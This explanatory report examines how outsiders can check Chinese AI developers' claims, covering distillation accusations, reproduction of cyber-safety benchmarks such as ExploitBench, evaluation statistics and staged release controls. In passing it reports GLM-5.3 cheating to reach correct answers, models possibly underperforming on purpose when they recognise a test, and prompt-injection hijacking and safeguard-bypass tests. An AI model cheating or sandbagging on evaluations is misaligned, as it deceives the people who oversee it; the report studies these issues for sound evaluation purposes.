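Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but US companies accuse Chinese developers of secretly distilling theirs. The dispute goes back to January 2025, when OpenAI said it believed DeepSeek might have trained R1 this way. SiliconANGLE reported that Microsoft had earlier warned OpenAI that people it thought were linked to DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

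Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published the most detailed accusations. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extends the accusations to seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five.

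| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages are calculated from Anthropic's totals. DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's, although its total is about half of Moonshot's. Anthropic may have chosen unusually busy days for the shorter periods, so even the averages are hard to compare. Anthropic gives no counts for MiniMax or SenseTime, but it says that MiniMax collected exchanges through a shell company that resold access to American models and that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors.

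In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to build Kimi K3. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies described distillation as central to these companies' model development, according to *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责* (Feng, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

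#### Evidence on the American side

Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to each company through IP addresses, details attached to requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

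Outsiders can't check these links without the account records. Anthropic says it published the February post to make the evidence available, but the post contains only descriptions, totals and an approximation of a prompt, not the logs. Anthropic has good reasons to protect private data and its detection methods. It also competes with the accused companies and uses the allegations to argue for export controls, so there is a strong case for letting an independent auditor inspect the logs.

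Anthropic's logs show what answers it sent out, but they are weaker evidence of how those answers were used. Anthropic says Alibaba used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. To confirm that, an auditor would need Alibaba's training records, or a watermark in Claude's answers that also turned up in Qwen. Anthropic may also have some evidence of what happened inside the companies, since it says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to monitor training runs.

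Outsiders can more easily test one of the allegations, Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models'. Both companies publish weights, so a customer could run the same prompts on the downloaded model and the hosted service and compare the answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this approach on 31 hosted versions of Llama and found that 11 did not match Meta's published weights. A mismatch can have innocent causes, such as the service running a compressed version of the model, so the customer would also need to check whether the answers looked like Claude's. Anthropic says DeepSeek forwarded requests only from selected users of certain coding tools, which a small test could easily miss.

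If Anthropic is right, this also contradicts DeepSeek's claims about user data. The forwarded requests allegedly contained working credentials for a Russian government database, which DeepSeek's anonymisation should have removed before it used the exchange for training.

#### How the accused side replied

The three companies had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In June, after reports that Anthropic had accused Alibaba in a letter, Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered their request for comment. Outsiders therefore have little from the companies to compare with the allegations, though the lack of a response is not an admission.

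Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied to Kratsios that Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). This is a good argument against Fable's outputs having played a large part in K3's pre-training. It is weaker against a short round of fine-tuning, and it has no bearing on the use of older Claude models. In its September account of Moonshot, Anthropic says that the vast majority of forwarded requests in a ten-day sample went to its Opus models, and it doesn't mention Fable. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's broader accusation better than Kratsios's specific one.

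Release dates also help check the claims in the government's advisory. Liu (2026), in *三大美国情报机构围剿中国AI，外交部商务部接连回击*, says the advisory accuses DeepSeek of using distillation to train V3 and R1, and lists Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used. Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, after the original V3 and R1 came out, so those Claude models could only have contributed to later versions.

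China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was common and that American companies also distilled Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Even if distillation is common, that would not show that any particular company had avoided distilling Claude. Liu objects that the advisory gives no independent evidence for its figures. An Bo, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Feng's newspaper that public evidence did not support calling distillation central, whether or not the companies had used American models' outputs, and pointed to their advances in efficiency. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* also notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

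*Anthropic指控中国大模型蒸馏* (野生编辑部, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, argues that Anthropic groups three different things together as "distillation attacks": breaking its terms of service, creating fake accounts and secretly forwarding users' requests. These do need separate evidence, because account records could prove that accounts were fake even if nobody trained a model on Claude's answers, and a company could have bought Claude transcripts for training without opening a fake account itself.

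Anthropic's allegations are partly documented, and their detail makes it quite likely that people connected to these companies used Claude on a large scale. There is much weaker published evidence about how much this improved any particular model. The size of that improvement matters for safety as well as competition. Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, distillation could pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. A company could therefore filter its web data carefully and still reintroduce such abilities by training on another model's answers.

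### Which claims outsiders can settle

Outsiders are best placed to refute claims that a specific text or kind of material was absent from training. They can sometimes support such a claim but rarely confirm it. The table assumes they have the model's weights but no help from the company.

| Claim | Can outsiders refute it? | Can outsiders support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We trained only on web pages and e-books" | Sometimes, by extracting text that came only from another kind of source | Weakly |
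| "We had a licence for this book" | Rarely; extraction shows use, and the rights holder would have to show that nobody granted a licence | Only if the rights holder confirms it |
| "We removed pathogen protocols" | Yes, by extracting one | Partly, if the model knows little and is hard to retrain |
| "We removed all personal information" | Yes, by extracting private details that were never widely public | Very weakly |
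| "This test was not in our training data" | Yes, if the model strongly prefers the published order | Weakly |
| "We did not train on this model's outputs" | Sometimes, if the provider watermarked them | Very weakly |
| "We anonymise user inputs before training" | Only if identifiable inputs leak or the model reproduces them | No |

DeepSeek's wording makes several of its claims harder to refute. It says it removes personal information "as much as possible", so finding a stranger's phone number in one of its models would not prove that claim false. Neither the weights nor a complete copy of the dataset would necessarily show whether DeepSeek intentionally used OpenAI's outputs, because that depends on what its staff knew and decided. An outsider would need to read the company's internal messages or talk to the people who chose the data.

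## Repeating safety tests without the company's help

Outsiders can check claims about test results more easily than claims about training data because they can rerun the tests. In August 2026, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Baptista and Chen noted in Reuters that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results. By the end of October, government institutes in the United States and Japan had repeated the test. The Japanese institute first got a score of 3.8%, then 52.1% from the same model after correcting its own set-up. A tester who stopped at the first score could have accused Z.ai of inventing its result.

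### Fixing the version

An outside tester first has to confirm that the model being tested is the one the company's claim describes. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. In August, DeepSeek put a new model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, on its API, but Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* reported this simply as the release of V4 Pro. CAISI's April scores can't confirm or refute a claim about the August model.

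A tester who downloads the weights can identify the exact version by publishing a hash of the files. The version behind a hosted service is harder to identify because the provider can replace the model or adjust its filters without telling anyone. To detect such changes, the tester can send the same few hundred prompts at the start, middle and end of testing. If the refusal rate jumps from 80% to 95% in three days, the provider has probably changed something, and the tester shouldn't combine the earlier and later results.

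### Choosing the weights or the hosted service

A safety test should use the version of the model that the company's claim covers, whether that is the hosted chatbot or the downloadable weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and never used Z.ai's API. It warns that the API might give different results, especially on safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, but this doesn't show how Z.ai's own chatbot would respond to them.

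Weights can also come in compressed versions, which store each number less precisely and may perform slightly worse. CAISI chose the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai seemed to use for its customers. To check its set-up for errors, it first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two ordinary tests, one in science and one in mathematics. This check takes little effort and is useful before any safety test. If a tester's scores fall far below the published ones, the set-up is probably wrong and should be fixed before going on.

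### Recovering the company's settings

The same model can get quite different scores depending on its instructions, tools and limits. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives many of these details. For PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI agent can train another model, it lists the agent software and its version, the randomness setting, the maximum answer length and the number of runs (three). The card also says that Z.ai removed some checks meant to stop the model from using outside AI services, because they raised false alarms. An outsider who left those checks in might get a lower score.

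Undisclosed prompts are a common problem. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. If Z.ai hadn't published that prompt, its mathematics scores would have looked inflated to anyone who repeated the tests. When a company doesn't publish its prompt, the tester can try several reasonable ones and report the full range of scores. A published score within that range isn't evidence that the company exaggerated.

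### Matching the elicitation

Weak elicitation gave Japan's AI Safety Institute a very misleading result when it tested GLM-5.3, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute gave the model 41 ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 exchanges for each. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 out of 16, below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

According to the logs, GLM-5.3 never called the tool that grades the work in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it got no marks for those tasks, whatever it had written. The institute then changed three settings that affected how the software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it returned earlier reasoning to the model at the next step. With the new settings, the model submitted something in every task and its average score rose to 8.34. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it doesn't know how much each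 contributed.

A tester who keeps changing settings until the score matches the company's will eventually confirm almost any claim. The Japanese institute had a better reason for its changes, since a model that submits nothing hasn't been properly tested. It also retested GLM-5.2 with the new settings, and that model's average rose only from 2.80 to 3.37. Testers can guard against selective reruns by deciding in advance which faults justify another run and by publishing both results.

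Refusals can also look like inability. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks, attempts the other 60 and completes 30. Its overall score is 30%, but it completed 50% of the tasks it attempted. Someone could train the refusals out of downloaded weights, so the 50% figure is usually the better guide to what the model could do, although it may be too high if the model refused the hardest tasks. Testers should count refusals separately from failures. CAISI reduces this problem for American models by testing their capabilities with the developers' external filters switched off.

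Repeating a test with the company's settings shows only whether its reported score can be reproduced. To learn how dangerous the model could be, the tester also needs to run the test with the best elicitation methods available. If the second score is higher, the company's figure may still be correct for the settings it used.

### Running enough trials

Suppose a company reports that its model gave harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests, and an outsider repeats the test and finds 9%. The second rate is nearly double the first, but if each test used 100 prompts, the difference is only four answers.

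A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain such a figure is. If many testers drew new samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. When both sides send *n* different prompts, the approximate interval for the difference between 9% and 5% is:

0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/*n* + 0.09 × 0.91/*n*)

The table gives this interval and the separate interval for each rate, using Wilson's formula, which works better for small percentages.

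| Prompts on each side | Company's 5% | Outsider's 9% | Difference, in percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 4.8% to 16.2% | −3.1 to 11.1 |
| 200 | 2.7% to 9.0% | 5.8% to 13.8% | −1.0 to 9.0 |
| 500 | 3.4% to 7.3% | 6.8% to 11.8% | 0.8 to 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.8% to 6.5% | 7.4% to 10.9% | 1.8 to 6.2 |

As long as the last interval includes zero, chance could plausibly explain the gap. The interval first excludes zero at about 311 prompts per set-up, but a planned test should use more because samples vary. If the true rates were exactly 5% and 9%, testing 311 prompts per set-up would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 640 prompts per set-up.

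With 200 prompts, the outsider's interval excludes 5%, but that isn't enough to refute the company's figure, which is also uncertain. If the company had sent 1,000 prompts, the outsider would need only about 220 for the same gap to be statistically significant. Nobody can do this calculation if the company publishes a percentage without the number of prompts.

Repeating a prompt adds less information than using a new one. If a tester sends 100 prompts ten times each, and the answers to any one prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. NIST's AI 800-3 argues that evaluations are more statistically valid when testers state which statistical model they use to analyse the results. In this case, they should say whether they treated repeated answers as independent.

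The number of tries per task also has to match the company's. A model that solves a task 30% of the time on one try will solve it at least once in three tries about 66% of the time. An outsider who reports the best of three will often get a higher score than a company that reports a single try.

### Grading the answers

Even with thousands of prompts, a biased grader can create a false difference. Most testers use another AI model to grade answers because people are slow and expensive. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is exactly 5%, as the company said. The outsider's automatic grader catches 85% of the harmful answers but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will report:

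0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.09

The grader alone produced the 9%, and more prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain. To find such errors, people who can't see the automatic grades should grade a random sample of the answers, including some that the grader called harmless. If they find the error rates above, the tester can correct the result: (0.09 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.05.

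The tester also has to know what the company counted as harmful. CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was accurate, so detailed but useless laboratory instructions would count against the model. That is reasonable for a test of safeguards, but a company that counted only accurate answers would report a lower rate of harmful answers for the same model.

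ExploitBench is easier to grade because its software runs the submitted code and checks what it does. But a model can still cheat to reach a correct answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model broke its instructions. A grader that checks only the final answer would count this as success. Z.ai guards against cheating in at least one of its own tests by limiting which websites the model can reach, and an outsider who skips that step could get a higher score because the model cheated.

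### Contamination and evaluation awareness

Contamination affects ability tests and refusal tests differently. The ExploitBench tasks all use known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Japan's institute points out that GLM-5.3 may have seen published analyses of these flaws, or attack code for them, during training. The score is weak evidence that the model could attack flaws nobody has described. The score still matters for safety because a memorised attack works on any computer that hasn't been updated.

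Contamination makes a model look safer than it is on a refusal test. If a company trained its model to refuse the test's exact questions, the model may still answer them when they are worded differently. A tester can rewrite each prompt and compare the results. A harmful-answer rate of 5% on the original wording and 15% on the new wording would strongly suggest that the published score doesn't apply beyond the test's exact wording.

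Private tests are the best protection, although a low score on one doesn't prove contamination elsewhere. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that CAISI created. That looks suspicious until one compares CAISI's results on a public test:

| CAISI's coding tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Ratio of odds |
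|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 2.2 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 2.2 |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they allow a rough comparison between an easy test and a hard one. GLM-5.2 was about equally far behind on both tests, so these results are not evidence that it had an unfair advantage on the public one. CAISI says its scores on the public test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, software and limits on length. These differences may explain more of CAISI's disagreement with Z.ai than contamination does.

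Evaluation awareness can push a score in either direction. A model that recognises a test may refuse more than it would in ordinary use, or it may do badly on purpose to hide an ability. It sometimes mentions the test in its reasoning, but it can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a better check is to give it the same request in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one. If it gives harmful answers 5% of the time in the artificial setting and 9% in the realistic one, a company and an outsider who used different settings could honestly report different figures with no error in sampling or grading.

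### Comparing the results

Several institutes have run GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or both on ExploitBench, so these models are good examples of how much results can vary between testers. The table converts the Japanese scores and CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 from a 16-point scale into percentages.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |
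| CAISI, July 2026 | 21.4% | – |
| British and American institutes, July 2026 | 24% | – |
| Z.ai, August 2026 | – | 54.4% |
| CAISI, September 2026, best of three tries | – | About 61% |

Z.ai's 54.4% is an average of about 8.70 points out of 16 per task. Japan's corrected average is 0.36 points lower. Over all 41 tasks, that is a difference of about 15 points, less than full marks for one task. CAISI's score is higher, as expected from the best of three tries. These results reproduce Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.3's score.

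The tests were also fairly cheap. 日本時事新聞 reports estimated usage fees of $679 and about 74 hours of running time for Japan's run of GLM-5.3. A university group or a newspaper could afford that, though it would need someone able to read the logs.

### The US government's evaluations

CAISI has published more detailed tests of Chinese models than any other government body named here. Its first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Its most recent, published on 17 September 2026, covers GLM-5.3.

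| Published | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | American models solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| July 2026, with the UK | Kimi K3 | 32% on ExploitBench; no full takeover of the target in 41 tasks |
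| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks |

To turn test scores into months, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It fits these values to the results of many models on many tasks, then finds when the best American models had the same ability. On its scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance on a task to 91%.

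The lag depends on which tasks are used to measure it. Using a broad set of benchmarks, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, tested the same model and GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks alone and estimated a lag of four to seven months. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber ability. These figures help show whether a company has compared its model with suitable rivals, but they don't measure safety.

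The joint test of Kimi K3 produced much less data. Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights, so the institutes had only a hosted version, which limited the tests they could run. Besides running ExploitBench, they had the model attack a simulated company network with no active defenders. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can do so, but not how often, since the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

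### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

In China, Concordia AI tests models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The platform gives each model a risk index in four areas. The index rises with a model's dangerous abilities and falls as its safety scores improve. In that report, the highest index had risen in a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risk, 17% for chemical risk and 50% for loss of control.

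A combined index can hide changes in its components. Suppose, with invented numbers and a simpler formula than Concordia AI's, that the index is ability multiplied by the share of dangerous requests a model fails to refuse. A model with ability 50 that fails to refuse 40% would score 20. A successor with ability 70 that fails to refuse 30% would score 21, so the risk would look almost unchanged. But if both models had open weights and an attacker removed the refusals, their scores would be 50 and 70. For downloadable models, readers should look at the ability score before the index.

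Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. In August, it announced that the risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

That is a far larger rise than the 17% to 50% in the first report. More capable models may explain much of it, and the jump in ExploitBench scores from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows how fast one ability can grow. But a new version of a platform can also bring new tests or a new scale. The safest way to measure the change is to compare old and new models using only Concordia AI's version 2.0 scores.

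### Objections to the outside tests

The US government has an interest in finding Chinese models weak or dangerous. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST. The centre, now called CAISSI on its website, says its tasks include representing American interests abroad and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

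Several of CAISI's results are hard to explain by bias alone. In its tests, none of 31 public attacks could hijack GLM-5.2, meaning trick it into working for an attacker while it handled emails or documents. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests. More importantly, Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was close to the Japanese result and below CAISI's. Japan is an American ally, so its agreement is not fully independent, but Z.ai had no reason to help CAISI.

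Bias is more likely to affect the choice of tests and comparisons than to lead to invented scores. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' external filters on and GLM-5.2 without any. CAISI explained that people who download GLM-5.2 get no such filters. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between downloading GLM-5.2 and using an American service, but it can't show that Z.ai's hosted service is less safe than OpenAI's.

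Tests run by competitors should be read with the same care. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's simulations, simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Outsiders can repeat the GLM-5.3 tests, so those results should count for more than the comparison.

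Concordia AI also has commercial ties, since DeepSeek paid it for a separate assessment. But its platform applies the same tests to Chinese and American developers, which makes it harder to favour one side without also distorting other developers' scores.

Another objection is that test sets reflect one country's concerns. CAISI's first evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. This matters to someone who wants a model to answer political questions, but it isn't evidence of biological or cyber risk. CAISI (2025) later expanded the set of questions and warned that the new scores weren't directly comparable with the old ones, so a change in scores between the two reports may come from the questions. China's filing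 tests have the opposite bias, and ChinAI describes CAICT assessments that also serve Chinese priorities.

The best way to account for differences in national values is to report political content separately from severe risks. Tests for severe risks depend less on those values, since a working attack on a browser is equally dangerous in Beijing and Washington. However, a model may refuse a request in English and answer it in Chinese, so testers should run the tests in both languages and publish both scores.

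### What open weights add and leave out

Open weights make many Chinese companies' test claims easier to check than similar claims about closed American models. A tester who downloads the model can return to the same copy a year later with better methods. The company can't see the test, block the tester's account or treat the tester's requests differently. The tester can also read all of the model's reasoning, while a closed service may show only a summary. Further training can then reveal abilities that prompts don't bring out.

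The difference is largest when testing for dangerous abilities. CAISI had access to versions of American models with their external filters switched off, but most outsiders get only the public services. If a public service refuses a hacking task, outsiders can't tell whether the underlying model could have done it. With GLM-5.3's weights, they can run the test without external filters. An American company's claim that its unfiltered model falls below a danger threshold may therefore be harder to check than a similar claim from Z.ai, even if the American company publishes much more about its testing.

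The largest models need expensive hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. A tester with less money may have to use a more heavily compressed version or pay another company to host the model. In either case, the tester then has to check that the model behaves like the original.

Testing a downloaded copy also can't reveal how well a hosted service's guardrails work, how quickly the company closes abusive accounts or what hidden instructions its chatbot receives. Outsiders have to test those through the service itself, which the company can change without notice, and it can also block their accounts. Some models have no public weights at all. A good safety score for the public version of MiniMax's M4, for example, wouldn't cover the capabilities that MiniMax reserves for selected Chinese institutions.

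## Checking claims about release decisions and internal controls

Reproducing a company's test result doesn't show outsiders whether the company acted on it. They can still check some promises about release decisions by working out what they should see if the company keeps them, then looking for it.

### Turning a promise into a prediction

Before the next release, an outsider writes down what should appear, where and by when, and what would count as a breach. If the outsider waits until after the release, a vague promise can be read to fit almost anything the company did.

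The outsider then asks how likely the same sign would be from a company that ignored its promise:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the sign if the company keeps the promise ÷ chance of the sign if it doesn't)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company really reviews its models before release. A sentence in the model card confirming the review is easy to write, so it might appear 95% of the time if the review is real and 80% of the time if it isn't. Seeing the sentence raises the outsider's confidence only to 54%, whereas its absence lowers it to 20%. The company gives up much more by withholding a valuable model from download. If 20% of companies with a real review would withhold a model at some point, but only 4% of companies without one, seeing this happen raises the outsider's confidence from 50% to 83%.

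### DeepSeek's next release

The first real check of DeepSeek's risk policy will come with its next model. DeepSeek would clearly break its promise if the model card published on launch day did not confirm that the model had been evaluated under the policy. If the card named only three of the policy's four risk areas, it would be worth asking about the fourth. Updates are harder to judge, because DeepSeek promises a card for each release of a general-purpose model and may not count every update as a release.

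DeepSeek also promises to approve the release of a model's weights separately from its hosted service. If it really makes two decisions, they should sometimes differ, with some models staying on the API or having their weights released much later. 程 requires the model card to list distribution channels, so the card should show which ones DeepSeek approved.

It could take years for a lack of held-back models to become suspicious. If a real review would hold back the weights of one model in five, ten models in a row would still be released without delay about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

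Outsiders have the least evidence for checking DeepSeek's promise about L3 models, which match or exceed the best controlled-access models in a risk area. DeepSeek promises to publish the weights of such a model only if it has recorded a safety margin, but it keeps the record private. Outsiders can test the models whose weights DeepSeek publishes to see whether any reach L3. If one does, the promise requires DeepSeek to have a margin record for it, which customers, journalists or regulators can ask to see.

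However, a model's tier can depend on the test. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software flaws. The best closed model in the same table scores 83.8%, so GLM-5.3 would be L3 under DeepSeek's rules. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scores 54.4%, well above the open-weight Kimi K3 (32.2%) but far below the best closed model (78.0%), so it would be L2. Outsiders should therefore choose their tests before the release. Otherwise, DeepSeek could cite the test that gives the lower tier, and a critic could cite the other.

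### Release controls that companies have announced

Three Chinese companies announced limits on a particular model in the second half of 2026.

| Model | Announced | Control | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Two-week delay before publishing weights; early access for security partners | The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | Cyber-related data removed from training | To avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability through open weights |
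| MiniMax's M4 | Early December | Some capabilities reserved for selected Chinese research institutions | None quoted in press accounts |

#### Z.ai's delay

Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to test GLM-5.3 and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

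Outsiders can confirm the delay, though sources disagree about its length. According to IT之家's report on *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai announced the weights on the evening of 28 August, while an article by the Italian technology company noze dates them to 25 August. Z.ai may have uploaded the files on the 25th and announced them three days later.

Z.ai's delay of 11 to 14 days, depending on which date is right, is weak evidence of a safety evaluation when taken alone, because other models have had similar gaps. According to NIST, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, 11 days later. Moonshot planned another 11-day gap for K3.1 Pro. Z.ai also announced the length of its delay at the start, which suggests it expected the model to pass.

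Outsiders have to trust Z.ai for the rest. The model card describes the settings for the hacking benchmarks in detail but gives no results from the two-week evaluation. The security partners could help by saying which version they tested, what they found and whether Z.ai fixed it. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

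A smaller version of the model may have avoided the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash but not yet those of the full model. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, according to noze. Flash may be much weaker at hacking, but anyone checking a staged release should find out whether the company also delayed the smaller versions.

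Z.ai's licence also requires any company with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a Z.ai security review before it sells access to the full model as a service. If a large cloud provider starts to offer GLM-5.3, outsiders can ask both companies whether the review took place. The clause does little to prevent misuse, since criminals are unlikely to have that much revenue and could ignore the licence anyway. It may do more to protect Z.ai's own hosting business.

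#### Moonshot's reduction

Moonshot has published two scores that partly document its claim to have reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. On the company's internal test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

If the scores are success rates, the reduction doubles the share of failures, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can try again, and if failures were independent, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²), compared with 90.5% for a single attempt by the unrestricted version. In practice, a model often fails the same task repeatedly, so a second attempt would help less. K3.1 Pro also outperformed its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability but did not reverse it.

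Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures until the company published the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks K3.1 Pro as the best downloadable model on 3 December, so outsiders can now measure its hacking ability, but not that of the unrestricted version.

The weights may also help outsiders check how Moonshot made the reduction. The company says it removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. However, Maier says that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it may retain much of what K3 learned about hacking. Outsiders can compare the two sets of weights, which should be very similar if the models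 share a base. They can also train K3.1 Pro on hacking tasks and measure how quickly its hacking ability returns.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid open-weight releases that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Outsiders can test this too, but the limit is loose. If the absolute frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could publish weights far more dangerous than any already available for download, as long as a closed model had stronger cyber capabilities.

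#### MiniMax's withheld capabilities

MiniMax reserves some of M4's capabilities for Chinese research institutions, which withholds the best evidence for its claims about those capabilities. If the public M4 can't break a cipher, that does little to show whether the full model ever could.

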